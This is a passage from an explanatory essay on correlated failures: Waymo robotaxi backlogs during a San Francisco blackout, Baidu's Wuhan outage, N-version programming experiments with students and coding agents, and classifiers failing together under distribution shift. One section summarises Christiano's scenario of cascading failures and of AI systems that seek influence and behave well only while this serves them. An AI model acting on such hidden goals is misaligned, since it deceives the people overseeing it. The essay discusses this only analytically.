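Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70 assistants each clear one request a minute, and that each of the 3,000 cars needs help once an hour on average, which makes 50 requests a minute. If the requests are independent, the number in a given minute typically differs from 50 by about √50, or seven. It exceeds 70 in about three minutes in a thousand, and the assistants then catch up almost at once. A manager who saw these figures could reasonably conclude that the team had spare capacity.

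Now the power fails in one city, and 600 of the cars each send one extra request every 20 minutes. This adds 30 requests a minute, for a total of 80. The assistants still clear 70 a minute, so the queue grows by ten a minute. After half an hour, 300 requests are waiting, and a new one waits about 4.3 minutes (300/70).

| Requests a minute | Time per request | Waiting after half an hour | Wait for a new request |
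|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 60 seconds | almost none | almost none |
| 80 | 60 seconds | 300 | 4.3 minutes |
| 90 | 60 seconds | 600 | 8.6 minutes |
| 80 | 75 seconds | 720 | 12.9 minutes |

In the last row, each request takes 75 seconds instead of 60, because a crossing full of confused drivers may take longer to judge. The team can then clear only 56 requests a minute, and the wait triples. A blackout could easily raise both the number of requests and the time each one takes.

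The table holds the rate of requests fixed. In practice the queue would grow more slowly, because a car that is already waiting would not send a second request. There would still be a threshold, which explains how a fallback can pass every small test and then fail. According to Waymo, the confirmation checks had worked during smaller outages. In the example, an outage that raised the total to 65 requests a minute would have caused hardly any delay and would not have shown what happens at 80. If the assistants answer every city from one queue, a blackout in San Francisco would also delay the answer to a car in Phoenix, where the traffic lights are working.

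The other fallbacks came under strain for the same reason. Between about 3 and 8 p.m., the city's emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times. SFMTA says the calls lasted two hours and 36 minutes in total, most of it on hold, and one staff member was on the line for 53 minutes. Firefighters moved some cars themselves, on a day when their department received 58% more calls than usual. Remote assistants, the hotline, retrieval crews and the emergency services were all fallbacks for a stuck car, and the same blackout put extra load on all of them.

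More remote assistants would help, but they would add to Waymo's costs. If each of the 829 cars in the blackout area sent a request every five minutes and the rest of the fleet carried on as usual, Waymo would receive about 200 requests a minute. It would need almost three times the staff in the example, and most of them would have nothing to do on an ordinary day. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, argued in Cyprus Mail that the government should make sure companies have backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Senator Markey has since asked the regulator to investigate the industry's use of remote assistants.

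A company can also make the waiting less harmful. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith distinguishes a car that keeps moving safely or reaches a safe state while it waits from one that stops in a live traffic lane where a human driver would not. He says the second kind arguably should not count as "level 4", the level of automation at which a car needs no human to step in. If all the waiting cars had been at the kerb, the same backlog would have annoyed passengers without delaying an ambulance.

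### Stopped cars that stop other cars

In the queue example, every extra request comes from the blackout itself, but on the street some stops also led to others. In pictures from that evening, Smith noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. Human drivers swerve around a stopped car or get stuck across the junction, which makes the scene more confusing for the next robotaxi. Waymo's filing lists erratic driving, congestion and stationary vehicles ahead among the possible reasons for the 1,593 stops.

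Suppose that each stop causes r further stops on average, and that each of those causes r more. If r is below 1, then 100 stops caused directly by the blackout lead to a total of

100(1 + r + r² + …) = 100/(1 − r).

With r = 0.2 the total is 125, and with r = 0.8 it is 500. If r reaches 1, the number of stops keeps growing until something else limits it, such as a shortage of moving cars.

The value of r depends on the street. One stopped car may cause no other stops where there is room to pass and the next vehicle has a human driver, but it may cause several on a crowded street where many vehicles are robotaxis. A company that doubles its fleet could therefore more than double the number of stops in a blackout. Estimating r for San Francisco would require the time and place of each stop, which Waymo treats as confidential.

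Feedback can also waste the assistants' time when cars block one another. If three robotaxis stand in a line and an assistant answers the last one first, that car still can't move. Smith speculates that poor handling of an overloaded queue could make delays grow beyond what a staff shortage alone would explain. Clearing such a jam may require choosing which car to free first, which is hard for a company that handles each car separately.

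Waymo's cars jammed again on 4 July 2026, this time without a power cut. KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026) reports that more than 30 got stuck in the only parking area for the city's fireworks show. The mayor wrote that by the end of the show, immobilised cars were blocking key streets and had trapped shuttle buses. Sam Gebler, president of the local firefighters' union, told KQED that when robotaxis travel in a long line and the first one can't handle a situation, the rest stop behind it in a "chain reaction".

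The July jam also had a second kind of feedback. BGR's *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (2026) describes electric cars that stood in the gridlock until their batteries ran out. A car with an empty battery can't act on an assistant's advice, so someone has to get through the same jam to move it. Clearing the cars took several hours.

### Christiano's argument about cascading failures

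In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano describes how this kind of feedback might end in catastrophe. In one of his scenarios, society depends on many automated systems that work well in the conditions they were trained for. A local shock, such as a natural disaster or a war, causes a few of them to fail. Their failures enlarge the disturbance and push other systems further from their training conditions, so those fail too. People also make mistakes as the institutions around them break down. Christiano fears that by then humans would depend too heavily on the machines to recover without them.

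The blackout resembles the early steps of this scenario. The power outage stopped some cars, the stopped cars changed road conditions for others, and the people meant to help fell behind. These events support the claim that one system's failure can change another system's inputs, and that human help may be scarcest when the systems need it most.

The blackout is weak evidence for the later steps. A competent driver would also stop behind a stationary car, so many of the later robotaxi stops may have been correct responses to earlier ones rather than errors caused by distribution shift. Waymo's figures also cover only its own cars, which ran similar software, so they can't show failure spreading from one kind of automated system to another. Recovery was easy by the essay's standards, since Waymo could suspend the service with one decision and resumed it in most areas the next day.

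Christiano's scenario also involves systems that have learned to seek influence and that behave well only as long as this serves them. Influence-seeking is not needed to explain why a taxi waits for an answer. The blackout therefore helps show how failures spread but provides almost no evidence about the motives he worries about.

### Wuhan, where the connection may have failed

According to Waymo, its cars in San Francisco could reach the assistants but had to wait for them. When more than 100 of Baidu's robotaxis stopped in Wuhan on 31 March 2026, the connection itself may have failed. *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, attributes the stops to a loss of communication between the cars and Baidu's cloud platform. Each car then followed its "minimal risk" strategy and stopped where it was. The article mentions several rear-end collisions and a passenger stuck on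 an elevated road for nearly two hours, although the police reported no injuries.

The article names no source for this explanation. One passenger did say customer service had blamed a network fault, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). But as of September, Baidu had still not published the cause.

If the explanation is right, the common cause in Wuhan lay inside the service, and the streets were the same as on any other evening, whereas in San Francisco the cause was the blackout. Both fleets had the same weakness: cars that could not get remote support stopped in traffic. Stopping may be the safest choice for one car in difficulty, since other drivers can usually get round it, but it is much less safe when a hundred cars stop at once, some of them on fast roads.

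Chinese authorities responded more forcefully to the Baidu outage than California authorities did to the blackout. They suspended new permits for driverless vehicles nationwide and halted Baidu's service in Wuhan, according to The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*. They later resumed issuing permits in some cities, as AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China resumes issuing robo-taxi permits after safety review* reports. Baidu's cars returned to some of Wuhan's suburbs in August. A draft national standard completed in June would require a car to handle the situation with its own systems when communications are unstable or remote assistance fails.

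### Crash rates and emergencies

Waymo's main defence is its average safety record. At the March hearing, its government relations director said that its cars had 88% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse in San Francisco than human drivers, according to The Voice of San Francisco. By November 2026 the company claimed 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer injury crashes across its driverless miles, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (2026). These are Waymo's own figures, but an independent analysis of federal data also found the crash rate per mile falling, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). Accidents in Los Angeles still tripled in a year as Waymo put more cars on the road.

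If Waymo's figures are roughly right, its cars prevent serious injuries throughout the year, and banning them because of one evening's failures could easily do more harm than good. William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, argued in Mass Transit that the cars could have avoided the jams if Waymo had let them proceed without the human check.

Critics worry about what happens in an emergency. Philip Koopman, a computer engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, told Cyprus Mail that after a badly handled blackout, regulators should demand proof that companies can handle an earthquake. A patient who waits 40 minutes longer for an ambulance doesn't appear in crash statistics, and the city's filing doesn't include what happened to this one. Harm can also rise faster than the number of blocked streets, because an ambulance can detour around one blocked street but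 can't get through if the detours are blocked too.

In December, responders could drive some of the stalled cars away. *Opening Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) warns that they would have to tow each of the newer vehicles that have no human controls. A fleet of such vehicles could do far more damage in the same blackout, even if it had fewer crashes on ordinary days.

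Waymo's fix addresses the cause of the December backlog. The company can now notify its fleet that a region has lost power, so that cars there can cross dark intersections without contacting an assistant, its product director told Wang (2026) in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. It has also set up an alert for spikes in requests about dark signals. In the queue example, removing the 30 extra requests a minute would bring the total back to 50 and eliminate the delays.

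The repair removes a human check, so if the software misjudges some kind of dark intersection, every car may make the same mistake with nobody to catch it. An earthquake could also take down the mobile network, and the cars might then receive neither the power-cut warning nor any help. The warning would have made no difference on 4 July, when the power was on.

Waymo's experience on freeways is another reason to be cautious about software repairs. In May 2026 seven of its cars drove into closed freeway lanes on one day, according to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026). The fleet returned to freeways in July after a software update, but on 5 November three cars entered another closed construction zone. Six days later California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state. CBS News' *California DMV blocks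 Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the November incidents followed corrective action by Waymo. Dark intersections and construction zones are different problems, but only another large blackout or a realistic exercise would test whether the December repair works any better.

The freeway order does not address the blackout, and neither the Department nor the Commission appears to have published findings on it as of mid-November 2026. Koopman and Cummings want companies to meet extra permit requirements once their fleets pass a certain size. San Francisco has asked the Commission to require companies to expand their emergency plans as their fleets grow and to test those plans in joint exercises with the city. The city can't impose these conditions itself because the state regulates driverless cars.

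## Separately written programs that fail on the same inputs

Waymo's cars ran similar software, so one weakness could stop many of them on the same evening. An old remedy is to have several teams write the program separately, in the hope that they will make different mistakes. Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed this in 1978 as *N-version programming*. N teams work from the same specification without talking to one another, all N programs run on every input, and the system acts on the majority answer.

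Suppose three versions each fail on a fraction p of inputs. The vote fails when at least two of them fail, and if their failures are independent this has probability

3p²(1−p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³.

For p = 0.001 this is about three in a million, so the vote would fail about 330 times less often than a single version.

The idea of using redundancy came from hardware, where duplicate parts often wear out at unrelated times. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* points out that independent failure does not follow immediately for software. A program's faults are present from the start, rather than developing through wear, and cause failures whenever an input triggers them. Two programs therefore fail independently only if their programmers' mistakes affect unrelated inputs.

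### The 1986 experiment

By the mid-1980s, the Airbus A310 used two separately written programs to control its flaps, and some engineers argued that separate versions would need less testing. That argument assumed that the versions would fail independently, which Knight and Leveson tested in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had 27 students, nine in Virginia and 18 in California, each write a program for the same simple anti-missile system. The program reads radar points and decides whether to launch an interceptor, using 15 conditions such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius.

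Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared 241 results per input with those of a reference program. They counted a program as failing on an input if any of the 241 results differed.

Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average program failed on about 700 inputs in a million. If the programs had failed independently at the measured rates, two or more would have been expected to fail together on about 126 inputs. They did so on 1,255, about ten times as many. At least three programs failed on 704 of these inputs, and eight failed on two of them.

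Programs from the two universities shared faults, so bad habits learned in the same lectures can't fully explain them. One Virginia version failed on 323 inputs, and a California version failed on all of them. The California version failed on only 936 inputs in total, so if the failures had been independent, the two would be expected to fail together less than once in the million tests.

Avizienis and several of his former students objected that the programs had been developed casually, and that disciplined development would have removed most of the faults. They pointed to their own experiment in Los Angeles, where programmers wrote six versions of a flight-control program under stricter rules. Of the 82 faults removed before acceptance, only one pair was identical.

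Around 1990, Knight and Leveson argued in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that counting identical faults does not test independence. Many of the faults that made their own versions fail together looked unrelated and were in different parts of the programs. They also argued that the 64-page Los Angeles specification fixed so much of the design that the versions had little room to differ. David Eckhardt of NASA later led an experiment with 20 versions and development methods close to those used in Los Angeles. His team, which included John Kelly, one of the critics, also found that failures were not independent.

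Knight and Leveson seem to have a much stronger case here, since the critics never published the failure data that would have tested their claim. The Los Angeles figures even give a weak reason to expect shared faults in well-tested software. Further testing after acceptance found only five faults, and again one pair was identical. The numbers are tiny, but testing may be better at finding one programmer's slip than a mistake that everyone is prone to make, including whoever writes the tests. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* models the resulting trade-off, in which debugging makes each version more reliable but may leave the versions less diverse.

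### Why separate authors fail together

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) had already shown that we should expect failures in separately written programs to be dependent. Of all the programmers who might have written a given program, a fraction θ(x) would produce a version that fails on input x. Inputs with a high θ are hard.

Now pick two programmers at random. On a given input x, each one's program fails with probability θ(x). Since the two choices are separate, both programs fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over the inputs that occur in use gives

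P(one version fails) = E[θ],

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The first term, (E[θ])², is the probability that both versions would fail if their failures were independent. The second is the variance of difficulty across inputs, which can't be negative and is zero only if every input is equally hard. So two versions chosen this way fail together at least as often as they would if their failures were independent, even if their authors never communicated. When the first version fails, the input is probably hard, so the second is more likely to fail too. The mathematics is the same as for the clinics' good and bad days, with hard inputs in place of bad days.

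The result is an average over all the pairs of programs one might have drawn. Eckhardt and Lee note that a particular pair may have no failures in common, but somebody commissioning two programs can't count on getting such a pair.

For example, suppose that 1% of inputs are hard, with θ = 0.1, and that no version fails on the rest. Conditions then change, and 20% of inputs are hard.

| | 1% of inputs hard | 20% of inputs hard |
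|---|---|---|
| One version fails | 0.001 | 0.02 |
| Two versions both fail | 0.0001 | 0.002 |
| Both fail, if independent | 0.000001 | 0.0004 |
| Error correlation | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| A vote of three fails | 0.00028 | 0.0056 |

At first, joint failures are 100 times as common as they would be if the two versions failed independently. After the shift, joint failures are 20 times as common as before, yet the error correlation has fallen slightly. The second version is exactly as good a backup as it was, since it still fails on a tenth of hard inputs, but hard inputs are now 20 times as common. An engineer who monitored only the correlation might wrongly conclude that the backup had improved slightly.

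The vote helps in both columns, but it fails only about 3.6 times less often than a single version, because it achieves only that much improvement on a hard input. Adding versions lowers the failure rate more slowly than it would under independence. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's hypothetical distributions, a single version fails on two in 10,000 inputs. Reaching one failure in a billion would take five versions if they failed independently, but 17 with the assumed variation in difficulty.

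Voting can even do harm on inputs that most programmers get wrong, because the majority will usually be wrong as well. With θ = 0.6, a single version fails on 60% of such inputs, a vote of three on about 65%, and a very large vote on practically all of them. Eckhardt and Lee also constructed a mixture of difficulties for which seven versions do best and adding more makes the system worse. They had no data on which mixtures occur in practice, and they thought the most damaging ones unlikely.

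### Deliberately different methods

If versions fail together because their authors find the same inputs hard, it should help to use methods that have trouble with different inputs. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, generalised the model to cover this. Let θ_A(x) be the chance that a version written by method A fails on x, and θ_B(x) the same for method B. One version of each kind then both fail with probability

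E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance replaces the variance and, unlike a variance, can be negative. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard for each method, with a failure chance of 0.1 on those inputs, as before. If the two sets of hard inputs don't overlap, the versions never fail together, which is better than independence. If the methods share half their hard inputs, the joint failure probability is 0.00005. This is half what it would be if they shared all of them, but still 50 times the independent figure.

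The probability that both versions in a mixed pair fail is at most the average of the probabilities for an A–A pair and a B–B pair, because E[θ_A²] + E[θ_B²] − 2E[θ_A θ_B] equals E[(θ_A − θ_B)²], which can't be negative. But if method A is much better than method B, two versions from A may still fail together less often than one from each. The formula doesn't show which differences between methods matter. For instance, two teams may use different programming languages and still fail on the same geometric cases.

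### The experiment repeated with coding agents

Hiring several teams is expensive, so N-version programming has been used mostly in a few safety-critical fields. Agents that write and run code can produce dozens of versions cheaply. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) therefore repeated the 1986 experiment with agents as the programmers. They gave the original specification to five agent systems running 23 models between them, and asked each model for versions in Pascal, Python and Rust.

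Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. Ron and colleagues ran those 48 programs on a million random inputs. Twenty-seven never failed, and the worst failed on 10,469 inputs. Two or more programs failed on 429 of the inputs, compared with the 115.36 expected if they failed independently.

That is 3.7 times the prediction. Comparing this ratio with the tenfold excess of 1986 is misleading, because the count treats an input on which two versions fail the same as one on which a third of all versions fail. The worst version also failed so often that it accounts for most of the 115 joint failures expected by chance. Among the 13 Pascal versions alone, 2.7 joint failures would be expected if failures were independent, but 419 occurred.

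Changing the programming language did little to stop versions from failing on the same inputs. Ron and colleagues compared 146 pairs of imperfect versions written in different languages, and in 81 of them, both versions failed on exactly the same inputs. Changing the agent system didn't reliably help either.

They then tried every possible vote of three, 17,296 in all.

| | One version | Vote of three |
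|---|---|---|
| Mean failures per million inputs | 387.44 | 130.99 |
| Share with no failures | 27 of 48 (56%) | 11,844 of 17,296 (68%) |
| Most failures | 10,469 | 419 |

Voting cut the average number of failures by about two thirds. If the versions had failed independently and at the same rate, the vote would have failed on about 3 × (0.00038744)² of inputs, or 0.45 in a million. The actual failure rate was about 290 times higher.

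The votes that failed averaged about 416 failures each, and none had more than 419. Since all the joint failures fell on just 429 inputs, these votes must have failed on nearly the same ones. The figures would fit a case in which 18 of the 48 versions share one mistake that affects 419 inputs. At least two of the three versions would then have the mistake in 5,406 votes, close to the 5,452 that actually failed. In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, θ would be about 0.38 on those 419 inputs and almost zero elsewhere.

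A good part of the improvement came from outvoting the one very bad version. Without it, a single version would average 173 failures per million instead of 387. If 17 of the remaining 47 versions share the mistake, the average vote would have about 123 failures per million, so voting would remove less than a third of the failures. Voting helped the students' programs more. Knight and Leveson report that a vote of three cut the programs' failure rate from 0.0007 to 0.00004, a reduction of about 94%. One experiment on one small program, with a single attempt from each agent, can't establish that agents are generally less diverse than students, but it isn't evidence that they are more diverse either.

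### Hard or ambiguous

Most of the agents' shared failures came from two of the 15 conditions, both of which test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. A correct check finds the smallest circle that contains the points, but many versions instead computed the circle that passes through all three, which can be far larger. For example, a circle of radius 5 contains the points (0,0), (10,0) and (5,1), but the circle that passes through all three has a radius of 13. If the allowed radius is 6, the shortcut gives the wrong answer. This mistake is easy to make even with a clear specification, because the shortcut works for many triangles.

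A second cause is harder to classify. The specification requires programs to compare numbers with a special function that treats nearly equal values as equal. The versions written by one Gemini model measured certain angles on the outside, as more than 180 degrees, instead of on the inside. The two methods are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but with the special function they sometimes disagree in borderline cases. Ron and colleagues blame the specification for not saying which angle to use.

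Four of the students had made a very similar mistake in 1986. They compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is also correct in exact arithmetic but sometimes wrong with the special function. Knight and Leveson blamed a poor understanding of numerical analysis and denied that ambiguity in the specification had caused any of the common faults they found.

The remedy depends on whether the programs fail because a sentence is ambiguous or because the problem is hard. Rewriting an ambiguous sentence can remove the fault from every version at once. Whether the programs were wrong at all is also debatable in that case, since a "failure" only means that they read the sentence differently from whoever wrote the reference program. If the problem is hard, clearer wording helps less, and the developers need tests aimed at the difficult part. Separately written versions can be useful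 here even without a vote, because developers can look for faults where the versions disagree. This does not reveal mistakes that every version shares.

### Twelve models and 224 problems

Failures also coincide when the specification is clear, so ambiguity can't be the whole explanation. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues used 224 programming-contest problems, each with a precise statement and one correct behaviour. Twelve language models wrote solutions in five programming languages from three styles of prompt, one of which asked for an unconventional solution. Nogueira and colleagues discarded programs that failed three basic tests and examined the rest.

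For the average problem, 65.9% of the pairs of faulty programs failed the same ordinary tests significantly more often than chance would explain. On edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, the share was 71.8%. (There were about twice as many edge-case tests as ordinary ones, which may account for some of the difference, since more tests make a given correlation easier to detect.)

They counted a program as reliable on a problem only if it passed every test. The average program was reliable 88% of the time, a vote of three programs 90%, and a vote of five 91%. To measure how much correlation had reduced the benefit of voting, they calculated the gain each group would have achieved if its programs had failed independently. Votes of three achieved 43% of that gain, and votes of five achieved 44%. By this calculation, a vote of five would have been reliable roughly 95% of the time if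 failures had been independent.

Their independence baseline assumes that every test is equally hard, which they list as a limitation. But in Eckhardt and Lee's model, separate versions fail together because some tests are harder than others. Someone relying on the vote suffers the same loss whether two programs failed together because they share a fault or because the test was hard for everyone.

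Using different models helped most. Votes among three programs by the same model captured 27% of the independent gain, compared with 44% for votes that mixed models. Varying the language helped less, and varying the prompt hardly helped, even when a prompt asked the model to be unconventional. Results also varied widely between pairs of models. GPT-OSS and Gemini-2.0-flash, the pair with the least correlated failures, captured 69% of the available gain in votes of five, while one pair of weak models did worse with five votes than a single program did on average.

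Nogueira and colleagues also inspected about 650 faulty programs by hand. For one problem, 34 programs showed 16 different patterns of failed tests, but most of them had the same underlying fault. They relied on overall quantities, such as the size of a grid, and ignored how the values in it were arranged. Comparing which tests two programs fail can therefore make them look more different than they are, and they might fail together on a new set of inputs.

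### What a vote is still worth

Both 2026 studies reject the assumption that versions fail independently, but they give different advice. Ron and colleagues conclude that N-version programming with agents is useful, because the average vote failed much less often than the average version. Nogueira and colleagues are more cautious, because no combination of models beat the best single model. GPT-OSS alone was reliable 98% of the time, compared with 97% for the best pairing, GPT-OSS with GPT-4.1-mini.

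Much of the disagreement is about what to compare the vote with. Someone who knows which model is best should probably use it alone, or spend the money on testing. In the repeat of the 1986 experiment, every admitted version written with OpenAI's Codex had no failures, so any one of them would have matched or beaten every vote. But a buyer often can't tell in advance which version is best. A version with 419 failures per million would pass all 200 random acceptance tests about 92% of the time.

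Voting appeals to a buyer in that position mainly because it limits the damage from a bad choice. The worst single version failed on 10,469 inputs and the worst vote on 419, a 25-fold reduction. That reduction matters more than the change in the average if harm grows quickly with the number of failures. Voting removed the failures unique to one version and left the shared ones, so the remaining failures all fell on the same few inputs.

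The value of a second version also depends on what the system can do when the versions disagree. Critics of the 1986 study complained that it counted a vote as a failure whenever most versions failed, even if their wrong answers differed and the system could have noticed. Knight and Leveson replied that a program which produces no answer has also failed. Either view can be right, depending on the system. Swedish railways ran two signalling programs in the Gothenburg area and turned the signals red if the results differed, so a disagreement only delayed trains. An aircraft's control system may have to produce an answer immediately, so a detected failure can be almost as bad as an undetected one.

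In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) reported clear evidence that diverse versions of a program bring some improvement over one version, but no agreement on how much. They considered it untenable to assume that versions fail independently, so an engineer has to assess the actual dependence for each system. This is difficult, especially for the most critical systems. Aviation regulators want catastrophic failures of these systems to be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can justify the independence assumption at that level. If an engineer reaches one in a billion by multiplying the failure rates of two well-tested programs, nobody has measured that combined rate.

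## Image classifiers and weather models outside their training data

The students and agents who wrote those programs worked from a specification, whereas a learned system has only examples. Two systems fitted to the same examples can rely on the same accidental pattern. Distribution shift usually makes such systems less accurate, but it makes them fail on the same inputs only if it breaks something they both rely on or brings in more inputs that are hard for both.

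### A cue that misleads two classifiers at once

Suppose two companies each train a classifier to detect cows in photographs. Nearly all the cows in their training photographs stand on grass, and few of the photographs without cows show any grass. A classifier can therefore do well on the training data by relying on grass as a cue. Both classifiers may then fail on photographs of cows on a beach, even though the companies never shared any code.

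To put invented numbers on this, suppose each classifier fails on 3% of photographs for private reasons, independently of the other, and both always fail when the cue misleads. If the cue misleads on a fraction q of photographs, then

P(one fails) = q + 0.03(1−q),

P(both fail) = q + 0.03²(1−q).

On ordinary photographs q is 0.1%. Then customers start sending in pictures from the beach, and q rises to 40%.

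| | Ordinary photographs | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| One classifier fails | 3.1% | 41.8% |
| Both fail | 0.19% | 40.1% |
| Both fail, if independent | 0.10% | 17.5% |
| Error correlation | 0.03 | 0.93 |
| Share of the first one's errors that the second gets right | 94% | 4% |

On 2,000 ordinary photographs, the two classifiers would fail together about twice on average if their failures were independent, and about four times with the shared cue. Independent failures would still produce four or more joint failures roughly one time in eight, so a tester could easily conclude that the classifiers were nearly independent and made good backups for each other.

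In the earlier example of separately written programs, hard inputs became 20 times as common, but the error correlation hardly changed. Each program failed on only a tenth of the hard inputs, so a second program was still somewhat useful. Here both classifiers fail on every photograph where the cue misleads, and the correlation rises with the number of such photographs.

Suppose the second classifier relies on horns instead of grass. After the shift, 40% of photographs show horned cows on sand and another 40% show hornless cows on grass. Each classifier still fails on 41.8% of photographs, but both fail on only 2.4%, an error correlation of −0.62. If their errors were independent, the correlation would be zero and both would fail on 17.5%. Accuracy falls by the same amount in all three cases, so the drop doesn't show how often one classifier is right when the other is wrong.

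### Different on familiar images, alike on new ones

A developer might try to prevent joint failures by training the two classifiers to make different mistakes. Suppose this works perfectly on familiar photographs, so that the errors particular to each classifier never coincide. The error correlation on ordinary photographs falls from 0.03 to about 0.001, but after the shift both classifiers still fail on 40% of photographs and the correlation is still 0.93. The training changed how they handle the occasional photographs that one of them gets wrong, but both still rely on grass. To make their failures after the shift less correlated, the developer would need photographs in which grass and cows do not go together.

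A *deep ensemble* averages the predictions of several neural networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights. The training data make the networks agree on familiar images, and researchers once hoped that the different starting weights would make them disagree on unfamiliar ones.

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, compared how much networks disagree on ordinary and shifted pictures, using 13 ensembles of five networks each. The ordinary pictures came from two standard labelled collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Other researchers had produced the shifted versions by collecting pictures separately or by blurring and fogging them. The networks disagreed more on the shifted pictures, but each network's own predictions were also less certain, with probability spread over more of the possible labels. When Abe and colleagues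 compared ordinary and shifted pictures on which the individual networks' predictions were equally uncertain, the extra disagreement almost vanished.

The networks disagreed more after the shift because each had low confidence on more of the pictures. If a background led every network to the same wrong label with high confidence, the networks would still agree, and a user who took agreement as a sign of safety would get no warning.

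The ensembles were more accurate than their members on shifted images, though a better single network could match them. Among single networks, accuracy on shifted images rises with accuracy on ordinary images along a nearly straight line, and the ensembles fell on practically the same line, including those that mixed different network designs. Abe and colleagues recommend ensembles as a convenient way to improve accuracy, but call it dangerous to assume that they solve single models' problems under shift. The study measured the accuracy of predictions and how much they differed, but not how often the networks failed together.

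In *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022), Baek, Jiang and colleagues measured how often two networks give the same answer, right or wrong. They found that whenever networks' accuracy on shifted pictures rises linearly with their accuracy on ordinary ones, agreement between pairs of networks on shifted pictures also rises linearly with their agreement on ordinary ones, with almost the same slope and intercept. Agreement can be counted without knowing the right answers, so they used it to estimate accuracy on unlabelled shifted pictures.

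In the cow example, accuracy falls from 97% to 58% while agreement rises from about 94% to 96.5%. On the benchmarks where agreement-on-the-line holds, accuracy and agreement fall together, so those shifts can't have acted mainly through a single cue that misled every network in the same way. When there is such a cue, estimates of accuracy based on agreement are badly wrong. A company that judged its cow classifiers by their agreement after the shift would conclude that they had improved.

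Falling agreement doesn't mean that errors are independent, though. Suppose two classifiers are each 60% accurate after a shift and agree on 60% of pictures. They disagree whenever exactly one is wrong, so exactly one is wrong on at most 40% of pictures. Since each is wrong on 40%, both must be wrong on at least 20%, compared with 16% if their errors were independent. The error correlation is therefore at least about 0.17. It could be much higher, because the classifiers also disagree when they give different wrong answers for the same picture.

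### Counting the shared mistakes

In *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers*, Hepburn, Zielke and Raulf (2025) measured *wrong agreement*, the share of test pictures on which two networks give the same wrong answer. They compared networks from the same *basin* with networks from different random starting weights. Two networks are in the same basin if blending their weights in any proportion does not increase error much.

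| Type of network | Wrong agreement, same basin | Wrong agreement, different starts | Accuracy of majority vote, same basin | Accuracy of majority vote, different starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 19.7% | 10.5% | 71.2% | 77.5% |
| VGG | 19.6% | 11.2% | 71.6% | 77.4% |
| Simple network with one hidden layer | 24.5% | 18.5% | 50.4% | 52.1% |

For the two deeper network types, networks from the same basin made the same mistake almost twice as often as networks from different basins, and their vote was about six percentage points less accurate. The same-basin ensembles came from pairs of networks that began with identical weights and then trained on separate halves of CIFAR-10. In this set-up, different starting weights made the networks' mistakes differ more than different training data did.

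The comparison probably exaggerates the effect. Hepburn and colleagues built the same-basin ensembles from blends of the two trained networks, and blends of the same pair are bound to resemble one another. Blending can also make a network less accurate, which by itself raises wrong agreement. The shift in this experiment was between the two halves of the training data, and the test pictures were ordinary. The experiment therefore shows that the way developers train networks can roughly double their shared mistakes, but it did not test what happens to those mistakes when conditions change in use.

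None of these experiments measured the error correlation of the same networks both before and after a shift. The jump from 0.03 to 0.93 in the cow example is possible, and an ordinary test would not reveal it, but how often real classifiers behave this way is unknown.

### Weather models trained on one record of the past

An AI weather model is a neural network that takes the current state of the atmosphere and predicts the state some hours later, then repeats the step to forecast further ahead. Developers train many of these models on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) makes by combining observations with a physical model. A heatwave hotter than anything in ERA5 is therefore outside the training data of all the models trained on it.

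In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) tested three leading AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, on record-breaking heat, cold and wind. For each patch of land outside Antarctica and each calendar month, they found the most extreme temperatures and wind speeds in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017, then looked for values in 2018 and 2020 that broke these records. In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, but one heatwave counts many times because it covers many neighbouring patches.

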